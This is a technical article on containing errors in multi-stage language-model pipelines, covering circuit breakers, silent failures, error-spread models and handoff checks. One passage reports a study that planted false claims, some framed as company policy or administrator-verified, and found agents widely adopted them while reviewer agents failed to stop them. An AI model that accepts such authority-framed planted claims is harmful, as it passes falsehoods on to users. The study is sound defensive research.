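# Circuit breakers that contain errors in multi-stage AI pipelines

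## What a multi-stage AI pipeline is and what a circuit breaker does in one

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a program that splits a job into steps, called stages, and feeds the output of each stage into the next. Most stages are single calls to a language model, though a stage can also be a search through stored documents or a query to an outside tool such as a database. The point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input is a handoff. A circuit breaker is a component that stops all flow through a handoff once failures pass a threshold, and later tests whether to resume. It is meant to keep an error from an early stage, such as a wrong number, out of a finished report, a customer database or a payment.

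*AI Chains* (2021), an early description of chaining, presented it as an interactive process. Users could open the chain and edit the intermediate results, so a person could catch a bad one. Frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI now make it easy to connect stages without a person between them.

A multi-stage AI pipeline might turn a company's annual filing into a short financial report. An extraction stage copies figures out of the filing, an analysis stage computes ratios and year-on-year changes from them, a writing stage turns the results into prose, and a review stage approves the prose or sends it back. Each stage gets only the text that the previous stage produced. The review stage therefore has no copy of the filing and can check only whether the report is consistent with itself.

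*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports experiments on a pipeline of this shape and gives an example of how it goes wrong. A filing lists the cost of goods sold as $63.1 billion, but the extraction stage outputs $71.2 billion. The analysis stage then computes a year-over-year rise of 8.3%, and the writing stage adds a sentence about cost pressure from supply chain disruption. The review stage approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the report explains an increase when the cost actually fell by about 4%.

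The analysis stage did its arithmetic correctly, but one of its upstream assumptions was false. An upstream assumption is something a stage takes for granted about what earlier stages give it. The analysis stage assumes that the text it receives contains a figure with a currency and a unit (format), and that this figure is plausible for a company of this size (range), comes from this year's filing (freshness) and matches the number in the filing (truth). A cost of $71.2 billion has the right format, lies in a plausible range and carries the right year, but it doesn't match the filing.

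Developers often leave such assumptions unwritten, and some are easy to break. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a program that read a model's output by line position, with three lines per item. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field shifted by one place, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been. Wu calls instruction-following "a distribution, not a contract". A human colleague might question that message or an odd-looking cost figure, but according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent built on a language model typically accepts flawed input as a valid premise for its own work.

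### Failures that look like successes

Web services attach a status code to every reply. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a bad request, and codes in the 500s mean a server failure. Ordinary monitoring tracks these codes along with response times and crashes. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies software that routes requests to language models from several companies. It divides failures into loud ones, which ordinary monitoring detects, and silent ones, which return 200 and pass every health check but contain the wrong content. By extension, a silent failure in a pipeline is one in which every component reports success but the content is wrong.

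Pandey and Singh ran into a silent failure when two processes handled the same conversation at the same time. Each process read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the earlier one. The model's input was missing turns and its answers got worse, but every request still returned HTTP status 200, which means success. They conclude that silent failures are the most severe, which may well be right, but only two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent.

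Tools fail this way too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query scientific databases, by sending them slightly wrong requests. A typical mistake was a misnamed filter. Eleven of the APIs answered at least one such request with a success code and a plausible but wrong result. In the worst case, the service ignored the filter and counted everything, returning a count 691 times too large. The researchers made the mistakes on purpose, so the results don't show how often an AI stage sends a bad request.

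A valid request can still be for the wrong thing. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a database query that runs without errors but groups the records by the wrong key, and another that includes trial accounts that, according to the model's explanation, were left out. In the running example, the extraction stage would make a similar error if it recorded one division's cost as the whole company's.

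Wu's study describes an incident in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, running mainly on the model Qwen3-235B. A malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the request returned an error 400. A logging function then wrote the error text into the channel that carried the job's data. The next model call had a prompt asking for patterns across a set of notes, but it received error messages instead of the notes. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

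Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible and relates it to gray failure, the established term for cloud systems that degrade while their failure detectors report good health. A gray failure gives the detector no signal, while a fail-plausible system also gives the human reader a false one. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 silent incidents, and a person reading the output noticed the problem in roughly 70% of them. The system's 4,286 unit tests kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase, which accounts for some of that result, and the study covered one system whose operators classified the incidents themselves. It is good evidence that such failures can last (one went unnoticed for 60 days) but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

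### From the fuse box to software

An electrical fuse is a strip of metal that melts and interrupts the current when too much flows through it. The heat in a wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces four times the heat. Early house wiring had no protection against this, and people who plugged in too many appliances could set their walls on fire. Engineers design a fuse to fail before anything expensive does, and somebody has to replace it after it melts. A circuit breaker also interrupts the current, but a person or a mechanism can switch it back on. Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in an 1879 patent application, although his commercial network used fuses.

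The programmer Michael Nygard brought the idea into software in his 2007 book *Release It!*. His chapter on the pattern, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker*, opens with those overheated houses. Nygard was concerned with cascading failures. "System failures start with a crack", he writes in a passage quoted by Toolshed Technologies (2007), and the crack spreads from one component to the next unless some mechanism stops it.

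Martin Fowler's note *Circuit Breaker* (2014), which credits Nygard with popularising the pattern, explains how failures spread. A call to a program on another machine can hang until it times out. If many callers are waiting on the same unresponsive service, they use up memory and connections that other work needs, and then fail too. The remedy is to wrap the call in an object, the circuit breaker, that counts failures. In Fowler's example, each call gets a hundredth of a second, and the breaker trips after five timeouts with no success in between. Tripping means that it stops letting calls or outputs through. Every call then gets an error immediately, so callers stop waiting and the load on the struggling service falls.

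Fowler's simplest software circuit breaker stays off until a person restores the flow. Like a fuse or a household breaker, it does not reset itself, and this is the similarity that matters for AI pipelines. Fowler's other version waits a while, lets one trial call through in what he calls the half-open state, and resumes the flow if the call succeeds.

Suppose this breaker sits in front of the extraction stage, and the model promptly returns a wrong answer of $71.2 billion. The breaker records a success because there was no timeout or error. In Fowler's code, a success also resets the failure count to zero, so one quick wrong answer after four timeouts would clear the extraction stage's record. Wu's system had conventional breakers on its model providers, and the main provider's breaker correctly opened at least once, but the 22 silent incidents still happened.

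A breaker for an AI pipeline therefore needs a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an output is correct. Nygard's kind of breaker didn't need a separate part to tell that a call had failed. The verifier might be ten lines of code that look up the figure in the filing, or a second model that reads the output and assesses it. Either can miss false figures, which the breaker then can't detect, or reject true ones, causing false trips that stop the flow when nothing was wrong.

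The pipeline also has to do something while the breaker is open. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* leaves this to the caller, but suggests that a credit card authorisation can wait in a queue and that slightly stale data is sometimes good enough to show. With AI stages, the substitute can itself fail silently. A weekly review job in Wu's system fell back on a simple text filter when its model call failed. The filter sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, and the status file recorded that a model had written them. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

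### Gates and breakers

A verifier can serve either a gate or a circuit breaker. A gate checks each output at a handoff and passes, blocks or labels it. Dip and colleagues built a gate for the results of tool calls. It repeats a suspicious call once, then releases the result, attaches a warning to it or withholds it, regardless of how earlier results turned out. A circuit breaker trips after a run of failures and then stops good outputs along with bad ones.

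An example with invented numbers shows why a pipeline might need both. Suppose the extraction stage produces 1,000 figures a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the gate behind it has an escape probability of 25%, which is the chance that a wrong figure gets past. Of the 20 wrong figures, the gate blocks 15 and lets five through. Then the layout of the filings changes, or the model's provider swaps in a new version, and half of the figures come out wrong. The gate still blocks the same share of wrong figures, but that now means it blocks 375 a day and lets 125 through.

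The number of blocks, however, has gone from 15 to 375. A breaker set to trip at 50 blocks in a day would stop the flow after about 133 figures, assuming the gate never blocks a correct one. By then about 17 wrong figures would have escaped, instead of 125. The breaker treats the errors the gate catches as evidence of others it is missing, which works when the errors share a cause. It does not improve the pipeline's ability to recognise any single false figure. If the $71.2 billion is the only wrong figure that month, the breaker has no run of blocks to count, and only the gate can stop it.

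*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "circuit breakers" for an unrelated method that interrupts harmful representations inside a single model.

A pipeline's defences act at different points as an error moves through it. The error changes form at each handoff, from a figure to a ratio to a sentence. A check may detect it, miss it, or give no result because the filing is missing or the verifier has crashed. If there is no result, the pipeline must either fail closed (stop) or fail open (let the output through). Enough detections trip a circuit breaker. The pipeline can also quarantine unverified output so that later stages cannot rely on it, with a provenance label that records where it came from and whether anything has checked it. Statistical methods can bound the share of errors that still pass. The damage from those errors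 depends on the blast radius, which is how much of the system, or how many requests, one failure affects. Somebody then has to find and repair everything built on the wrong figure.

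## How an error passes from one stage to the next

The simplest estimate of a pipeline's reliability assumes that its stages succeed or fail independently. If each of n stages is right with probability p, the whole pipeline is right with probability pⁿ. A pipeline of ten stages that are each right 99% of the time is therefore right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If each stage is right 95% of the time, that falls to about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

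The same rule gives the longest pipeline that succeeds with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p. A pipeline can have up to 13 stages at 95% accuracy per stage, 68 at 99% and 692 at 99.9% and still have at least an even chance of running without errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

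The product rule assumes that no stage repairs an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that each stage spoils a correct result with probability 5% and repairs a wrong one with probability 20%. If x is the share of wrong results after one stage, the share after the next is 0.8x + 0.05(1 − x). The share levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, whereas under the product rule it approaches 100%. After ten stages, 19% of results are wrong, compared with 40% under the product rule.

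Independence is also doubtful, because stages can fail for a shared reason, such as a table in the filing that no model reads correctly. A pipeline of ten stages with 95% accuracy each would be right 95% of the time if all the stages failed on the same filings, but only 50% of the time if no two ever failed on the same one. Shared failures therefore raise the pipeline's overall accuracy in this calculation, but they make checking less effective, because a review stage that fails on the same filings as the extraction stage won't catch its mistakes.

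### When earlier errors cause new ones

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. They tried Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

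To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. The much larger Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, so the length of the conversation was no longer the problem. Planted errors still lowered their accuracy. This may be because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

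Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning also helped with long calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Under the product rule, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are from 2025, so a p of 0.95 in the product rule is probably too low for simple steps today.

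Reasoning cannot correct errors at every stage, though. In the adding task, the words from all earlier turns were still in the conversation, so a model did not need to rely on its old totals. But the analysis stage in the financial pipeline has no source for the cost of goods sold other than the $71.2 billion it received, so it has to start from that figure however carefully it reasons.

Sinha and colleagues also tested remedies. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns helped it keep going for longer, which works in a task that doesn't depend on older turns. Telling models to recheck their previous total was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context, the limited amount of text a model can take in. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

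The adding task is artificial, so the researchers also read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Their criterion was loose enough to include agents that just kept repeating a failed action. These figures suggest that the effect exists outside the adding task, but they are a poor measure of its size.

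### A model of how a false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that pass between agents, meaning language models with assigned roles that read each other's messages. A pipeline stage that calls a model is an agent in this sense. The paper describes the spread of a false claim with mathematics similar to that used for epidemics.

The model tracks one false claim at a time. The adoption probability sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the claim in its output at round t. An agent can adopt a claim without repeating it, as the writing stage does when it explains a cost increase that never happened. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 otherwise. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The correction rate δ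 is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round because it either notices the mistake or forgets the claim.

Take an agent i that has not adopted the claim. Agent j passes it on with probability β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), so it fails to do so with probability 1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms over every agent j. One minus that product is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that has already adopted the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Putting the two cases together gives the rule for the next round:

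sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

When all the adoption probabilities are small, their products with each other are negligible. The bracket is then close to β times the sum of aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), and the factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to one. For all agents at once, the rule becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t)

where s(t) is the list of adoption probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying by the same matrix again and again eventually makes the list grow or shrink by a constant factor per round. Here that factor is 1 − δ + β·ρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim spreads if the factor is greater than one, which means

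β·ρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If two agents read each other, a message can go back and forth forever, but there is only one route of each length from each agent, so ρ(A) is 1. If four agents all read each other, a message can go to any of three others at every step, and ρ(A) is 3. For a hub that exchanges messages with three workers, ρ(A) is √3, or about 1.73. In a one-way chain, every route stops at the last stage, so ρ(A) is 0.

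An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose the writing stage and the review stage send drafts back and forth, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, so the growth factor is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3, or 1.2. Only the writing stage starts with a false claim. The adoption probabilities for the writing and review stages are 0.90 and 0.30 after one round, 0.82 and 0.46 after two, and 0.76 and 0.55 after three. Their average rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.65 after three rounds, and approaches 1 − δ/β, or two thirds. If the two stages corrected errors more often, with δ = 0.4, the growth factor would be 0.9. The average would fall to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.28 over the same three rounds, and the claim would eventually die out.

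### Where the growth condition goes wrong

Suppose the four stages of the financial pipeline run once each in a row, with no route back, and β is 0.9. A false figure from the extraction stage then reaches the analysis with probability 0.9, the writing with 0.81 and the review with 0.73. Since ρ(A) is 0, the growth condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. The test therefore classifies the chain as safe, even though the error reaches the last stage in almost three runs out of four. The condition describes long-run growth, but a chain ends after a few steps, so the risk depends on β at each handoff. At β = 0.3, the error would reach the review in fewer than 3% of runs.

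The measurements of Xie and colleagues contain the same contradiction. Their appendix defines the chain as five agents, each reading only the one before it, so its spectral radius is zero. In 20 trials of five rounds each, 92% of the agents had picked up the planted text by the end. The best-fitting values were β = 0.92 and a correction rate of δ = 0.005, at which an adopted error would take about 138 rounds to fade by half.

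In networks with loops, the condition can err in the opposite direction, by predicting growth when an error reaches few agents. Many of the fitted correction rates (δ) are zero or close to it, and when δ is zero, any loop meets the condition, however small β is. In a hub-and-workers system, Xie and colleagues' defence cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 4%, but the condition still predicted growth because the fitted δ was zero.

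The formula has a deeper problem when there are few agents. If the writing and review stages in a loop each start with a 2% probability of adopting the claim, the probability given by the formula still climbs to two thirds. But if the claim is present at the start of only 2% of runs, neither stage has anything to pass on in the other 98%, so the true share of runs with the claim cannot exceed 2%. The approximation can work well for an epidemic, where a small s means a few infected people in a large population, but a pipeline has perhaps five stages, each of which either holds the false claim or doesn't.

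The evidence for the model is also weaker than its close-fitting curves suggest. For each network layout, the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four points. The planted text was a meaningless random codeword, so the test shows whether agents copy text but not whether they believe it. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of attacks with meaningful false claims, the typical gap between curve and data was about 17 percentage points. They describe their risk indicator as a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee". The growth condition adds little for a system of this size, but the round-by-round rule is still useful for thinking about a pipeline because it separates how readily each handoff passes on an error from how often stages correct one.

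### False claims in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in six real software frameworks for connecting agents, each running three or four agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as a hub with workers, and AutoGen and CAMEL as group chats in which every agent reads every message. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% had on average in LangChain. Agents assigned as reviewers or quality testers did not reliably stop it.

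These rates come from a harsh test, in which the researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's own instructions, which a language model is trained to follow. The experiment therefore shows what happens to an error once an agent has fully accepted it, not how often agents accept errors. The paper does not name the model behind the agents, so it is unclear how far the rates apply to the models of late 2026.

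A second experiment tested whether a false claim in an ordinary message affected the final output. The claim almost never had an effect when it was stated plainly, except in MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it affected 46.7% of outputs. When the attacker presented the same sort of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it affected 85% to 100% of outputs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. So β depends heavily on how an error is presented. The figure of $71.2 billion is probably more like the company policy than the plain claim, because it reaches the analysis stage in the expected format, as the official result of the stage whose job is to supply it.

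Where an error starts matters just as much. In both hub frameworks, a claim planted in the hub reached 100% adoption (which the paper calls "infection"), compared with 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it was planted in a worker. Everyone receives the hub's output, including its mistakes, but workers can spread an error only if the hub repeats it. The first stage of a one-way pipeline is in a similar position to the hub because every later stage depends on its output.

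Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They corrected the claim at different steps and counted the rounds of work that already contained it. On average, they found 1.0 affected rounds when they corrected it at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. The count has to rise because affected work accumulates until the correction. It is a fair measure of how much work somebody would have to redo, but it does not show whether agents also resist a late correction more strongly, as the researchers' term "consensus inertia" implies.

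### A chain in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found almost the reverse. They had chains of models write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two models and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They split each answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported claims. In the three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

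Part of that fall comes from the choice of models. Each model's average score matches the average score of one position in the chain to the last digit, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always third. LLaMA-3-70B may simply write answers that get lower, and therefore better, scores. In a further experiment that varied the order, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA-3-70B last and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so its score improved by 0.08 to 0.09 after it read other models' answers, a little over half of the headline fall of 0.15.

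With GPT-5.3 last, the hallucination score improved but accuracy did not. Accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791, practically the same as the 0.792 average with GPT-5.3 first. The scoring method may explain this. It combines a language model's judgement with a comparison of each claim to a list of reference facts, so a true but unusual detail can count as unsupported. A model that deletes such details gets a better score.

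Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one model to the next, and their results fit this explanation in part. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims and moved another 19.4% closer to the facts. It left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it distorted or removed something true. It changed the meaning of the remaining 1.6% in some other way. Correction seems to have been the largest effect, but some of the improvement came from removing claims.

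In the LangChain and MetaGPT systems of Xie and colleagues, the false claim spread even though later agents saw the accumulated earlier work. A model can compare answers when it has the original prompt and every earlier answer, rather than only the previous output, but this difference alone does not seem to explain the disagreement with Xie and colleagues. Seeing more earlier outputs can even increase an agent's exposure to the claim. If β is 0.6, the next agent adopts the claim with probability 60% when one earlier output contains it, and with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, when three do.

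A better explanation is that the agents could catch some errors from general knowledge but not others. Every model has been trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis, so each one can recognise a false statement about it without outside help, but an agent can't work out from general knowledge whether a company has moved its data. The tasks also differed. Jamshidi and colleagues had each model rewrite the same text, which encourages corrections. In the chains of Xie and colleagues, an engineer wrote code based on an architect's design, and no agent had the main task of questioning that design until the review. Xie and colleagues also tracked a single planted claim, whereas the hallucination score averages over everything in an answer and can fall even if one serious error survives.

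The financial pipeline is more like the migration notice example than the photosynthesis one. A later stage might have learned in training that chloroplasts make glucose, but it cannot check this year's cost of goods sold unless someone gives it the filing. Errors about a particular document, customer or database are likely to have a high β, and errors about common knowledge a lower one.

### Workers behind a hub

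The hubs that Xie and colleagues infected passed the false claim on to all the other agents. But a hub also sees every worker's output and can reject a bad one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like strong evidence for such hubs. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents under a central coordinator amplified them only 4.4 times.

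The study compared a single agent with four ways of combining several agents. In the independent version, a final step joined the workers' outputs without comparing them. In the centralised version, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third version, agents debated as equals. The fourth had a coordinator but also let workers message each other directly. The study covered 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement across web research, finance, planning, office work, programming and command-line tasks. The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini (2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Claude Sonnet (3.7 to 4.5) families.

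Kim and colleagues define the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the amount of text in the agents' logs. These factors are not error rates, since a single agent failed 53% of the tasks and no arrangement could have failed 17 times as often. The arrangements differed much less in the share of tasks they solved. The third column of the table gives each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

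| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical analysis, the amplification factor on its own did not help predict a system's performance after they accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658). The coordinator solved more tasks than independent workers (46.3% against 37.0%), but it only matched a single agent with the same computing budget.

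If each of n workers is wrong with probability e, and a checking hub detects a wrong output with probability d, then one worker's error gets past the hub with probability e(1 − d). The chance that at least one error gets past is at most the sum over all workers, n·e·(1 − d), even if the workers tend to fail together. Without the hub, the bound is n·e. For four workers that are each wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 20% without a hub and 5% with a hub that detects three in four errors.

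The factors 4.4 and 17.2 do not count errors, so d cannot be estimated from them, and their ratio of 0.26 does not imply a detection rate of 74%. The study's breakdown of error types is a better guide, but only a rough one, because a coordinator changes how the workers divide the task as well as checking their output. Forgotten context was less common with a coordinator than with independent workers (8.3% against 24.1%), as were logical contradictions (9.1% against 16.8%). Accumulated numerical errors fell by only about a fifth, from 23.2% to 18.3%.

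The calculation so far assumes that the hub makes no errors, but a hub that summarises or combines the workers' results can introduce its own. If it does so with probability h, the bound becomes h + n·e·(1 − d). The hub then lowers the bound only if h is smaller than n·e·d, the number of worker errors it is expected to catch. For example, if there are four workers, the hub and each worker are wrong 5% of the time, and the hub detects a fifth of the workers' numerical errors, then n·e·d is 4% and the hub raises the bound from 20% to 21%. At a detection rate of 75%, n·e·d would be 15% and the hub would lower the bound to 10%.

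## Detecting that an upstream assumption has failed

The false figure of $71.2 billion reached the final report because the analysis stage used it without a check. Developers can list each stage's assumptions about the output of earlier stages and add code at the handoff to test them. Most of these assumptions fall into seven kinds.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The model leaves out one of three expected lines | Compare the output with a schema |
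| Units | A figure in thousands arrives where the next stage expects millions | Keep number, currency and scale in separate fields and compare them with the expected ones |
| Range | A cost is negative, or ten times last year's | Compare the value with fixed limits or with its predecessor |
| Completeness | Only three of four quarters arrive | Count rows and empty fields |
| Freshness | The figures come from last year's filing | Compare the document's date with the reporting period |
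| Statistical distribution | Retrieved documents suddenly match the questions poorly | Compare recent values with a reference window |
| Source | Error messages arrive in place of notes | Check a label that names the stage, document and model version |

Most of these checks take a few lines of code, but somebody has to think of them. Wu reviewed 15 of the silent incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to test the kind of thing that failed. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 incidents.

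### How long silent failures last

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems with two or more AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. Paul and Nandy sorted them by where the failure began:

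- retrieval of stored documents: 25.3%
- generation of text: 20.7%
- tools: 19.3%
- orchestration, meaning the scheduling and retrying of steps: 18.7%
- integration, such as mismatched data types between components: 16.0%

In 51% of the incidents, the system passed all its health checks while its output was wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true gap may be larger, because the collection can't include silent failures that nobody has noticed. The percentages are less certain, because the company incidents come from a small number of organisations and most of the open-source ones involve two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

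One incident involved a system that answers questions from stored documents. Such a system turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for documents whose embeddings are similar to the question's. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A scheduled job rebuilt the index of documents with a new embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, while questions still went through the old one, text-embedding-ada-002. The two sets of numbers were no longer comparable, and the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. (Even 0.41 is surprisingly high, since embeddings from separately trained models usually have similarities near zero. The paper does not explain it.)

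The retriever always returned a fixed number of best matches, however poor they were, so the next stage wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

A check on the source would have caught this earliest. If the index had included the name of the model that built it, the retriever could have compared that name with its own model's when loading the index and aborted startup, before any wrong answers went out. Other checks could have caught the fault within minutes or hours, but one common kind would have missed it.

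### Typed interfaces and schemas

A schema is a machine-readable description of the data that a stage accepts. For the cost of goods sold, it might require a positive number, a currency code from a fixed list, a scale (units, thousands or millions), the end date of the financial year and a page number in the filing. A program called a validator splits the model's output into fields and checks the type and permitted values of each. If a field fails, the validator returns an error that names it, and the pipeline can block the output or send the error back to the model for another attempt.

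Named fields would have prevented the shifted titles in Wu's system, where a program identified each field by its line number. A schema should also permit an explicit "not found", because a model that has to supply a number may invent one.

*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), which concerns data pipelines in general, places these checks when a programmer writes the code, when the system plans a run, and when the run produces data. The first two checks can reveal that two stages don't fit together, but they happen before the model has answered, so an AI pipeline depends mostly on the third. The system that *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes runs this third check before storing any result, so it never stores a table with unexpected gaps.

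Schemas can cover completeness too. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) has a language model write a contract for each stage, which can require the output to have as many rows as the input. A separate monitor warns when a stage loses 30% of its rows or when the share of empty values rises by 20 percentage points. If one of four quarterly figures went missing, the 25% loss would be below the monitor's threshold, but a contract requiring equal row counts would catch it.

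In a test of 35 faulty requests to software tools and 10 harmless ones, a schema check alone caught only 8 of the faulty ones (Gupta, 2026, *ToolContractGate*). Some of the 27 it missed requested the wrong tool, used an outdated version or lacked a permission, and others skipped a required confirmation or declared stronger side effects than the contract allowed. A fuller contract with ten checks caught all 35, although for three of them it only gave a warning and let the request through. Gupta designed the faults around the checks, so the perfect score confirms that the code works as intended but is little evidence of how it would handle faults nobody planned for. The contract also cannot detect a service that changes its behaviour behind an unchanged interface.

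A schema check would not have caught the re-indexing incident on any of the nine days. Both embedding models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so the new embeddings had the right format.

### Conditions on meaning

A precondition must be true before a stage runs, and a postcondition must be true afterwards. *Soteria* (2026) defines a tool's contract as a pair (P, Q), where P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the inputs and outputs together. It also allows rules about the order of steps. In its example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation.

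For the analysis stage in the financial pipeline, P could require that this year's and last year's costs use the same currency and scale and cover periods one year apart. Q could require that last year's cost, increased by the reported percentage, equals this year's. A program can check both conditions without a language model.

Checking P and Q separately also helps locate the fault. If P is false, the problem lies upstream. If P is true and Q is false, the error arose in the analysis stage. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds on the same separation between what an agent may assume about its environment and what it must guarantee.

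Leaving out P causes false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that language models tend to write simple postconditions that ignore the inputs, and that verification software then reports errors for inputs the function was never meant to handle. Without P, the percentage rule above would likewise reject every answer when last year's cost was zero, because the percentage change is then undefined.

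Exact conditions can also fail to give a result. *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition* (Gong, 2026) describes a language in which an ASSERT statement passes a model's mathematics to a symbolic solver before the next step runs. The solver verified 85% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the ten models tested, the most common failure was an expression that the solver could not process. When this happens, the check doesn't establish whether the answer is right, so the pipeline must either stop (fail closed) or continue with an unverified answer (fail open).

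Some conditions are too vague to check with code. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evaluate such conditions, which it calls neural invariants. One example is that each tool call must serve the purpose stated in the step before it. The paper tests these invariants on records of failed runs, using GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to find the step that caused each failure. Accuracy was 25% to 78% on one set of public records and 22% to 34% on a harder, hand-built set. Finding the cause of a failure in a long record is harder than checking one handoff, but the results suggest that these conditions are better suited to warnings than to automatic blocks.

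### Comparing recent inputs with older ones

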